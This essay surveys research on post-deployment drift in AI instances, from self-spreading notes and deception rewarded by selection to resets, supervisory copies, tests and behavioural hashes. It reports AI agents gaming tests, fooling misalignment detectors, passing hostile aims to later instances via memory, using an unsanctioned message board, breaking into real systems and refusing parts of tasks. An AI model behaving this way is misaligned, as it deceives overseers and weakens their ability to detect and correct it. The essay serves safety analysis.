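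The domestication reply is most convincing for weight files, which developers usually test before release, and less convincing for notes. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed unintentionally by favouring certain animals. A software company that copies its fastest programming instances could unintentionally spread a note those instances carry, such as "skip the tests". Boudry and Friederich also say that human culture evolves fairly blindly when people copy habits without thinking about them. Memory entries that software stores and retrieves without anyone reading them seem to fit that description.

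They also argue that when developers freely borrow features from one another's systems, family lines become tangled and selection has less to act on. This is true if instances are what is selected, but not necessarily if the features themselves are. If bookkeeper 413 gets 412's script from a colleague, the firm gains less by choosing 412 as a parent, but there is now one more copy of the script.

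### Learning towards the wrong target

Even people who control which instances get copied have to measure the qualities they want. Lo and Zhao model mathematically how errors in this measurement matter when AI systems inherit what their predecessors learned.

In the model, each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. The same action succeeds for everybody, so a line whose members all make the same choice dies out the first time they are wrong. In the long run, a line grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success.

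Suppose the first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. Nearly everybody still chooses it with a probability of 40%, but one individual in 10,000 belongs to a line that already chooses it with a probability of 60%. If $p$ is the new chance of success and $f$ is the old habit, the better-adapted line has a growth advantage per generation of

$$\Delta = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

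Here $\Delta$ is about 0.081, so the adapted line grows roughly 8% relative to the rest each generation. Because it starts rare, it needs about 114 generations to make up half the population, and until then selection alone can't do much for the population as a whole.

Inherited learning avoids this wait because the majority can change its habit. Suppose each generation closes a tenth of the gap between its habit and the best one, and passes on the result. After $t$ generations, $0.9^t$ of the gap is left, which is about a tenth after 22 generations. The growth lost through a bad habit is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so by then about a hundredth of the loss is left. Selection alone took 145 generations in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

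They also model agents that direct their own improvement by generating several variants of themselves, keeping the best and learning from there. The same improvement took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. Their proof that inherited learning beats selection in the long run requires learning to be effective enough, which in this example means that each generation closes at least 8% of the gap.

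Faster learning is an advantage only if it moves the agents toward a better habit. Suppose the software that evaluates the agents wrongly treats 30% as the best habit. The agents then move from 40% to 30%, and generating more variants only gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving as they move, while their loss of growth rises from 0.081 to 0.192.

A smaller mistake can take longer to correct. If the evaluator's target is 50%, the agents improve at first, then stop improving with about a quarter of their original loss remaining. Selection still favours the rare line with the right habit, but its advantage is now only 0.020 per generation, so it would need more than 400 generations on average to reach half the population.

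Similarly, in one competition, successive generations of Tan and colleagues' agents did better on the system's own test but worse on the real leaderboard. Lo and Zhao cite an agent that got a perfect score on a test for invented tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

In their model, the population eventually recovers because reproduction depends on actual success, regardless of the evaluator's output. AI instances may lack this safeguard. If a firm uses customer ratings both to guide its AI bookkeepers' learning and to decide which ones to copy, errors in the ratings will distort both the learning and the selection.

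### AI systems that design their successors

People may sometimes choose between AI systems they did not design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. This allocation determines a system's fitness, so people control selection but not variation.

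A mutation in DNA usually makes a small, random change, but an AI system could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with its designer. Harris therefore models evolution as movement along the branches of an endless tree, with no return to an earlier design. Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because each system could design a worse one.

Long-run success depends on the average growth of a system's whole line of descendants, which Harris calls its lineage exponent. Suppose system A triples in its first generation, but its successors only replace themselves, while system B and all its successors double. After one generation, A's line has three members and B's has two, so a developer who judged only by that generation would choose A. After ten generations, A's line still has three members and B's has 1,024.

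Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the best designs found so far while other lines experiment. Exact copying makes selection more effective here because the variation comes from design and the copies keep what worked, whereas the argument about error correction treated exact copying as a way to prevent evolution.

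The same result applies to unwanted traits that people reward by accident. Harris supposes that a system gains computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it:

$$f = f_{\text{useful}} + f_{\text{deceptive}}$$

If usefulness and deception vary independently, selection drives both to their maximum. Suppose two systems each get 5 units of fitness from usefulness, and the second gets 1 more from deception. If their descendants are like them, the second line will outnumber the first by about 38 to one after 20 generations.

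Harris suggests basing the allocation on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. Systems could still learn to exploit the tests. And if a single bad system could cause a catastrophe, a high average would not be very reassuring.

### A rare aim that spreads through memory

Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems. An argument by the researcher Alex Mallen depends on it. Seth Herd had argued earlier that AI agents based on language models will have long-term memory, and that memory changes alignment, meaning how well a system's aims match what its developers intended. As an agent accumulates beliefs and habits, the aims it acts on may change too. Mallen adds a reason why some harmful aims might spread from one instance to others. His argument, which he sets out in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time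 spread of misalignment* and in earlier writing, has the following steps:

1. A model's aims can vary with context. A model that behaves well in nearly every session may adopt a harmful aim in a few unusual ones, such as when it has an especially ambitious task.
2. Some sessions leave behind notes, code or public posts that later instances read.
3. An instance with a long-term aim has a reason to pass it on, because more instances would then work towards it. An instance that cares only about its current task has no such reason.
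4. So an aim that is too rare to show up in tests before release may become common afterwards.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss in testing. If an aim appears in one session in a million, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of finding it, but the aim would appear about a hundred times in a hundred million sessions of ordinary use. Mallen imagines an AI that usually focuses on its task but occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. In one such session, it leaves a note encouraging later instances to care about the problem. If some of them do, and write notes of their own, the concern may eventually become strong enough to motivate serious action against the developer. He acknowledges that the original motive could be reasonable.

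Good evidence supports the first two steps, including the cheating experiments and Grok's "MechaHitler" answers. The third step rests on plausible reasoning, but nobody has clearly seen a harmful long-term aim arise in ordinary use and spread this way, and Papadopoulos and colleagues had to breed their self-spreading messages.

Mallen considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers, but quite unlikely with current models because they are unreliable and poor at secrecy and long-term planning.

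Because one note in a shared store can reach every instance, the argument relies less on selection among instances than it may seem to. Selection then acts on the notes, favoring those that lead their readers to repeat them.

One critic doubts that text can carry such aims well, because the weights stay the same and training has given them a strong tendency towards a particular character. The critic thinks that even a deliberate search would struggle to find a note that made a current model consistently hide its aims while pursuing them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal to pass on self-spreading messages supports this view. But a note with many readers doesn't have to persuade most of them. If 200 instances read each note and 1% of them adopt its aim and write another, the number of notes doubles each round.

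The critic also expects memories that help in the short term to outcompete those that help only later. A note that helps with today's task can prove useful hundreds of times a year, while one that takes six months to help has only two chances. The process can select strongly or select for distant results, but doing both takes a lot of resources. Mallen replies that selection doesn't have to create the long-term aim. An ambitious task might produce it, or an instance might arrive at it by reflecting on what it wants, and then preserve it deliberately. The number of rounds of selection then matters much less, though the aim still has to survive competition from notes that help sooner.

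A third objection is that selection among text memories during use is unlikely to produce power-seeking aims if reinforcement learning has not. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, puts the model under stronger pressure. On this view, the habits most likely to spread are ones developers already see in training, such as careless work and cheating on tests. The experiments so far fit this prediction, since cheating spread much more readily than any larger aim. The critic concedes that the argument is weaker if developers work hard to prevent scheming in training but do nothing about it afterwards.

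Mallen answers that use differs from training in a way that may affect how a model thinks. A training exercise leaves almost nothing in the world when it ends, but a real project continues, and later instances may finish or undo it. An instance that wants the project to succeed therefore has a reason to care what its successors will want. The critic accepts that long-term thinking is more natural in these conditions, but still doubts that text memories would turn it into scheming. Both worry more about other kinds of memory, such as continual training of the weights.

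Another participant in the discussion points out that many instances may learn separately at the same time. If each of a thousand instances has a 0.1% chance of developing a harmful aim, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. How much this matters depends on whether such an instance can influence the others.

### What companies say about the risk

Developers usually assess a model's alignment before or soon after they start using it. Mallen argues that they should also consider whether its aims will stay the same. In a 2026 survey of company reports, he found only one that discussed the spread of harmful aims during use. According to Redwood Research, xAI's report on Grok 4.1, OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 and Meta's on Muse Spark did not mention such spread.

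The exception was Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company used heavily itself and released to only a few customers. The update rates the overall risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also considers the possibility that something an instance comes across in its work could trigger a harmful aim. The instance might then try to pass the aim to others, or carry it past the limit of its own context through compaction.

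Anthropic expects such attempts to fail or be discovered. Instances communicate mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, which software or employees monitor. If a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of instances within a few days, somebody would probably notice. A first attempt would also probably be clumsy. The report recognises that instances could communicate with less monitoring on the open internet, but considers the risk low because so few people were using the model. Noticing a problem after a few days helps only if the harm is slow or reversible, and the report limits its claim to those cases.

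Mallen thought this analysis largely sound, but complained that the report's overall assessment of the model's alignment never returns to it. That assessment draws heavily on tests and early internal use, so it provides little evidence about aims that might develop later. He also expects one of Anthropic's reasons to stop applying soon, because the report relies partly on Mythos Preview being too careless to make and carry out secret long-term plans, and newer models are likely to be better at this. Even if earlier models caused no such trouble, newer ones still might, because their greater abilities would make it possible.

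Later events cast some doubt on the assumption that people would notice quickly. OpenAI's agents used their unsanctioned message board for about five days in July 2026, though OpenAI's safeguards may have differed from Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's next risk report, in August, downgraded the company's February verdict on its own safety. Webull describes one of the lapses Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. This shows that unexpected behaviour can go unnoticed for days, although a refusal is very different from a spreading aim.

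Other evidence counts against the idea that harmful behaviour is already spreading between instances. Anthropic later investigated several incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with other agents. The company found the same two faults across the incidents, recklessness and a tendency to disregard evidence that the systems were real. It had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, so the shared faults more likely came from training than from anything the instances passed to one another.

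## Whether error correction for weights misses the main source of drift

Suppose bookkeeper 412 misunderstands its client and writes in its notes that expenses under $500 need no receipt, when the client said $50. If a disk fault later damages the note, an error-correcting code will restore it exactly, including the mistake.

A code can't do better, because it accepts any message the software stores. In the Hamming code described earlier, 16 of the 128 seven-bit strings are valid, one for each four-bit message. A stray flip makes a valid string invalid, which reveals the damage. But when an instance writes something new, the computer calculates new check bits, so the result is valid whether the message is true or false. The code can therefore restore what 412 wrote but can't show whether 412 should have written it.

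Error-correcting codes and redundant hardware can guarantee that computers store data and run programs correctly, but they don't control how a correctly running program changes an instance's notes, tools or weights as the instance learns. The claim that protecting stored weights misses the main source of drift means that most drift comes from these changes.

The claim that error correction misses the main source of drift is easy to defend. With good codes, stored weights should almost never change by accident, whereas in Shao and colleagues' malware experiment, harmless work was enough to weaken refusals without changing the weights. Developers who replace a model every few months may change its behaviour even more, and codes don't prevent that either. But developers choose those changes, unlike 412's note about receipts, and usually test them.

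### What defenders of long-run stability accept

*AGI and Lock-In* accepts the claim, although it relies on error correction to preserve goals for millions of years. It states that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, some of this learning could shift them. According to the paper, such shifts might be exceptionally rare, but it is hard to be confident of this.

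They also give a reason why AI might drift less than people do. People's values change in response to starvation, aging, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped our ancestors. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could remove or weaken such tendencies in the system.

Shulman, a co-author, has made the same concession elsewhere. Remmelt Ellen, who argues that advanced AI cannot be controlled, had attributed to him the view that error-correcting codes would keep self-copying space probes obeying their orders. Shulman replied that this overstated what the codes do. He said they let the same programs remain available for eons and evaluate later changes, but don't cover every change that could come from learning. He added that such changes might be stable for other reasons.

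The disagreement is therefore about whether other measures can prevent the drift that error-correcting codes can't. *AGI and Lock-In* judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, by resetting, supervising and testing its AI systems. The paper assumes an institution with uncontested power, which could use slow and expensive methods because it could stop anyone else from using faster AI. A bookkeeping firm with competitors could not rely on such methods. The paper claims only that such stability is feasible, and leaves open whether anyone would pay for it.

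### The claim that no correction can work

Forrest Landry and Ellen, who has tried to summarise Landry's arguments for other researchers, go much further. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to their theory, a self-sufficient population of AI systems would evolve towards expanding itself until the Earth became uninhabitable for biological life, and no design could prevent this, even in principle. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years.

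Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any method of keeping AI aligned is a kind of error correction. It detects an effect, compares it with some reference and corrects it.
2. An error is easy to define for a bit, but harder to define for a neural network or an automated economy.
3. The parts of an AI system affect their surroundings in far more ways than the system can track.
4. Some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last or multiply, so those parts become more common.
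5. Correction removes the harmful variants that it detects, which leaves more room for those it misses.

The second step is right, and the note about receipts is a small example. Error correction can restore a flipped bit to its correct value, but no check bits exist for good judgement. In *The control problem*, a longer version of the case, Ellen adds that fixing errors in one layer of a computer system shows little about how to find them in the layer above. Correction also takes time, and harmful effects can spread before it happens. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Ellen argues that, in physical terms, control operates only through the AI's computations, while evolution operates through every interaction between the AI's parts and their environment.

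People could control an AI system without tracking all its side effects, if they could keep the important ones within bounds. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature, without tracking individual air molecules. To show that control must fail, the theory needs another premise, that preserving an AI system's goals against evolutionary pressure takes more control than any type of system could have. *What if alignment is not enough*, a summary of the theory by another writer, states this premise explicitly but leaves its proof to other work. Readers on both sides of the discussion that followed identified the premise as the crux.

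One critic in that discussion objected that small errors need not build up, because engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within the systems' limits. A supporter replied that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even though the company and its regulator had procedures to prevent this and two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The example shows that controls can fail at a level nobody is checking, but not that they must eventually fail badly enough to kill everyone.

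Redundancy might also work above the level of bits. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that AI may reach a threshold of reliability beyond which redundancy makes it far more reliable still. Majority votes have such a threshold. If five independent reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Copies of one model, however, tend to make the same mistakes, so *AGI and Lock-In* recommends using votes only to guard against drift that is effectively random. If harmless work makes every bookkeeper less careful in the same way, a vote among them won't help.

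In another reply to Ellen, a commenter proposed a large population of copies that check each other's entire software state and switch off any copy that has become corrupted. This works against hardware faults but not against drift from learning. Learning also changes an instance's state, so a check strict enough to catch every learned change would switch off every instance that had learned anything.

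### Resetting instances

The simplest way to stop learning from causing drift is to undo the learning. Shulman proposed this in 2010 for emulations of human brains. An organisation would save the state of an emulation it trusted, run copies of it briefly, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its values could change. If a job required training, the organisation could save a new snapshot after the training and run short-lived copies of that.

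What would this cost the bookkeeping firm? Suppose that each day an instance learns a tenth of whatever it doesn't yet know about its client. On day $n$ after a reset, it then starts work with a share $1 - 0.9^{\,n-1}$ of all there is to know. Suppose also that each day it has one chance in a thousand of picking up a lasting change in what it is willing to do. By the end of day $n$, the chance that it has changed is $1 - 0.999^{\,n}$. For a thousand instances over a year, the results are:

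| Reset | Average share of client knowledge | Instances with changed restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0% | 1 by the end of each day |
| Every week | 25% | 7 by the end of each week |
| Never | 97% | 306 by the end of the year |

With daily resets, all thousand instances start each morning identical, and every client has to explain its invoices again. Weekly resets keep a quarter of the benefit of learning. Without resets, the instances become good at their jobs, but nearly a third end the year with some change in their restraint.

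Snapshots offer a better tradeoff. If the firm lets each instance learn for 30 days and then resets it to its day-30 state every night, the instance starts each morning with 96% of the knowledge. However, about 30 of the thousand snapshots will already contain a change in restraint, and unless a test catches these, the nightly reset will restore the fault. The knowledge also goes out of date, and at a rate of 1% a day, about a quarter of it would be wrong after a month.

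These rates are invented, and real drift may be much less steady. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds went wrong within 60 rounds, which a busy instance might complete before its first reset. If 412 has sent advice to other agents or posted it on a website, a reset also doesn't remove those copies, and a fresh instance can pick the advice up again, much as Grok 4 found its supposed surname on the web.

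The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), objected that relying on brief copies of a single version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Notes are easier to merge than brains, but merging weights can still go badly, as it did in Gilestro's lines of merged models, which collapsed.

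Hanson also doubted that copies need to share values as closely as Shulman supposed. People with different aims already coordinate through property, contracts and trade, and copies with identical aims can still coordinate badly. A firm could therefore let its bookkeepers differ but limit what any one of them can do, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments.

Resets would also raise serious moral concerns if AI systems were moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. *AGI and Lock-In* acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that an institution built on them could be a moral catastrophe. It responds that the same treatment might be harmless to minds very different from ours. It also considers whether unscrupulous people could use these methods, which doesn't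 depend on whether the methods are right.

Shulman relies on consent. Some emulations might agree in advance to be deleted, either for a cause or because they believed that a close enough copy would preserve what matters about them. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Someone who thinks similarity is what matters might see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. But Shulman also expects organisations to use training to make emulations more willing to be deleted, which makes their consent less reassuring.

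### A protected file of goals

Resets would matter much less if learning couldn't affect an AI system's goals. *AGI and Lock-In* considers systems whose goals are separate from the rest of their thinking, perhaps written as an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). Designers could then protect the formula with error-correcting codes and check its hash before every decision. The original argument about exact copying would apply to the goals, however much else the system learned.

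Current language models have no such formula. The nearest equivalent is a file of written instructions, like the one that Menon's software stores separately from an agent's memories. An operator can make this file read-only, which would have stopped the self-spreading messages described earlier from getting into agents' personality files.

But a model may not follow an instruction even when the text is intact. In the simulated investment fund, Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit after its system prompt changed to an environmental goal.

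Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small static file. He saw no reason to expect a large mind's values to be generally separable from its other parts. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may change along with their skills. Detecting and removing the resulting differences could take a lot of resources.

Even separate goals have to refer to the world through concepts that the system learns. Suppose 412's file contains an instruction to protect the interests of the client's staff, and the client then replaces half its staff with AI agents. The instruction is intact, but it doesn't settle whether the agents count as staff. *AGI and Lock-In* describes shifts in the meaning of concepts as an especially difficult source of drift.

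### Supervision by unchanged copies

An institution could put such questions to a fresh copy of the original system. The copy would have had no earlier chance to drift, and it would need to learn only what the decision required. Its answer might still depend on how the case is explained, so *AGI and Lock-In* suggests starting several copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss their conclusions.

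Fresh copies could also supervise experienced ones. In the paper's example, an AI researcher works on a topic for a long time, and copies that have spent much less time on it approve every new insight or design. The supervisors might not be able to judge each decision, but they could block catastrophic ones.

They would need some way to recognise drift. The paper proposes three signs:

- The experienced system's wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
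- A fair summary of its wishes would convince a less-informed copy that it had broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- Its judgement depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

These signs would catch some cases, but they can't always distinguish drift from learning. An expert may have good reasons for a conclusion that shocks a newcomer.

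Suppose 412 approves a large payment to a new account because the client explained the change two months ago. A fresh copy sees only an unusual payment. If it blocks the payment, the firm loses part of the benefit of an experienced bookkeeper. If it asks 412 for the background, it has to rely on the instance it is checking. The firm can reduce this problem by showing the copy the client's original message, but then the copy needs more and more of 412's experience to do its job.

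That experience can affect the supervisor too. A fresh copy that read a team's record to look for cheating might pick up the habit, as many agents did in Vaid's experiments. To address this danger, *AGI and Lock-In* suggests resetting both the tested system and its testers if even a few testers raise the alarm. It also suggests that supervisors watch parts of a system's internal activity to notice a change of goals without reading whatever caused it, though this would require better tools for interpreting that activity.

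When supervisors can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an inferior but safe option and keep its AI systems away from the information that caused the disagreement. Taken to an extreme, this would mean halting philosophy and even technological progress. The paper also warns that these methods would block changes of mind that come from reflection, including ones that most people would welcome.

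### Testing instances as they learn

Testing puts instances into simulated situations as they learn, to try to predict bad actions that supervision would catch only when an instance attempted them. *AGI and Lock-In* recommends concentrating these tests on emergencies and other high-stakes cases. Testers who are at least as capable as the instance should be able to spot any flaw in a simulation that would reveal it as a test.

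Testers cannot simulate some situations. For example, an instance could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which it could easily check but the testers would have no practical way of finding. The paper proposes supervising an instance whenever it meets an input of this kind, or examining its internal activity for signs that it plans to misbehave.

Ordinary tests have a more basic weakness, because only instances that pass remain in use. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures. Developers correct only the drift they can see, so the rest accumulates. This is also the last step of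 Ellen's argument, and it can be true of a particular test even if control is possible in general.

Suppose 1% of the firm's sound instances drift each day. A test catches 99% of these, and the firm replaces them with fresh ones, but the rest pass every later test. So each day, 0.01% of the sound instances become undetectably unsound. These make up 3.6% of the population after a year and 31% after ten years. If the firm also resets every instance once a month, the share never rises above 0.3%, because a reset removes even the faults that testing misses.

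Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and in whether a test could detect it. Agents that drifted detectably were replaced by aligned ones, whose traits came from the current population. Alignment declined slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the population lost about as much between rounds 100 and 200 as between rounds 10 and 20. The decline slowed because the test had removed most of the agents that drifted quickly, leaving those that drifted slowly. But when few agents had a low tendency to drift at the start, misalignment built up before the test could remove those that drifted quickly.

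A second simulation covered training a model directly against a misalignment detector. Each correction made the model somewhat more aligned but also taught it to make the detector overestimate alignment. Actual alignment fell while the detector's estimate stayed high. When the researchers assumed that fooling the detector would also damage the model's abilities, alignment no longer fell to zero.

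Their evidence from real models is weaker. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary examples of following instructions, which neither encouraged nor discouraged alignment, then gave it dilemmas written as emails. In one, the model was asked to help a company lobby against compulsory off-switches for AI, and could give either an accurate assessment or misleading arguments that would protect its own freedom. The training made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed more, but its misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers call the results inconclusive. The experiment also tested changes to weights, so it provides little evidence about instances that accumulate notes.

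Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. They also raise a good objection to their own argument. If random changes tend to disrupt alignment because it is a specific condition, they should also disrupt hidden misalignment, which is specific too. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were many more ways to be misaligned and undetected than to be aligned, and the researchers knew of no test of this.

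### Logging, signing and restoring memories

Much of what instances learn is text, so operators can manage it as programmers manage code, by recording which session wrote each entry, keeping every old version and restoring one when something goes wrong. Anthropic's memory service for agents offers this. Menon stores memories in plain text files so that users can inspect them and track changes with standard tools.

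A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the entry unaltered. This would stop an outsider from adding false notes to 412's folder undetected. But 412 would also sign its mistaken note about receipts, and later instances might trust the note more because the signature was valid.

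Suppose 412 wrote that note on day 10 and the client notices the error at the end of day 40. If the firm restores the memory as it was on day 9, it loses 31 days of notes, most of them probably useful. If it deletes only the one note, later entries that relied on that note remain, such as a list of approved expenses. A log makes these easier to find, but a person or another AI system still has to decide which entries are wrong. This is hardest when no single entry is wrong, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where the strategies that weakened refusals came from ordinary software repairs.

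### What the original weights are still worth

Harmful changes may not be visible in the notes, so it helps to look for them in behaviour. Menon proposes a "behavioural hash". An operator asks an agent a fixed set of questions, condenses the answers into a short string and compares it with an earlier one. If the two differ by more than a chosen threshold, the agent has drifted. Unlike an ordinary hash, this one has to give similar strings for similar answers. The questions also have to be ones whose answers the change would affect.

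It also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose the firm updates 412's memory 100 times, and each update changes a random 1% of its answers. If the firm allows a difference of up to 2% and compares each version only with the one before, every update passes, although about 63% of the answers may have changed by the end. If it compares each version with the original, the third update fails.

Recorded answers could serve as this baseline, but only for questions somebody asked at the time. With the original weights, the firm can start a fresh instance years later and ask both it and 412 new questions. Shulman had this use in mind when he said that codes keep the same programs available to evaluate later changes. A difference in their answers shows the firm what to investigate, but not which version is better, since 412 may have learned something that the original got wrong.

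The original weights also let the firm replace an instance that has drifted. Suppose 412 starts approving false invoices, and nobody can work out whether the cause is a note, a script or an adapter. The firm can shut it down and start a new instance from a file whose hash matches the one it tested, though the client will have to explain its invoices again.
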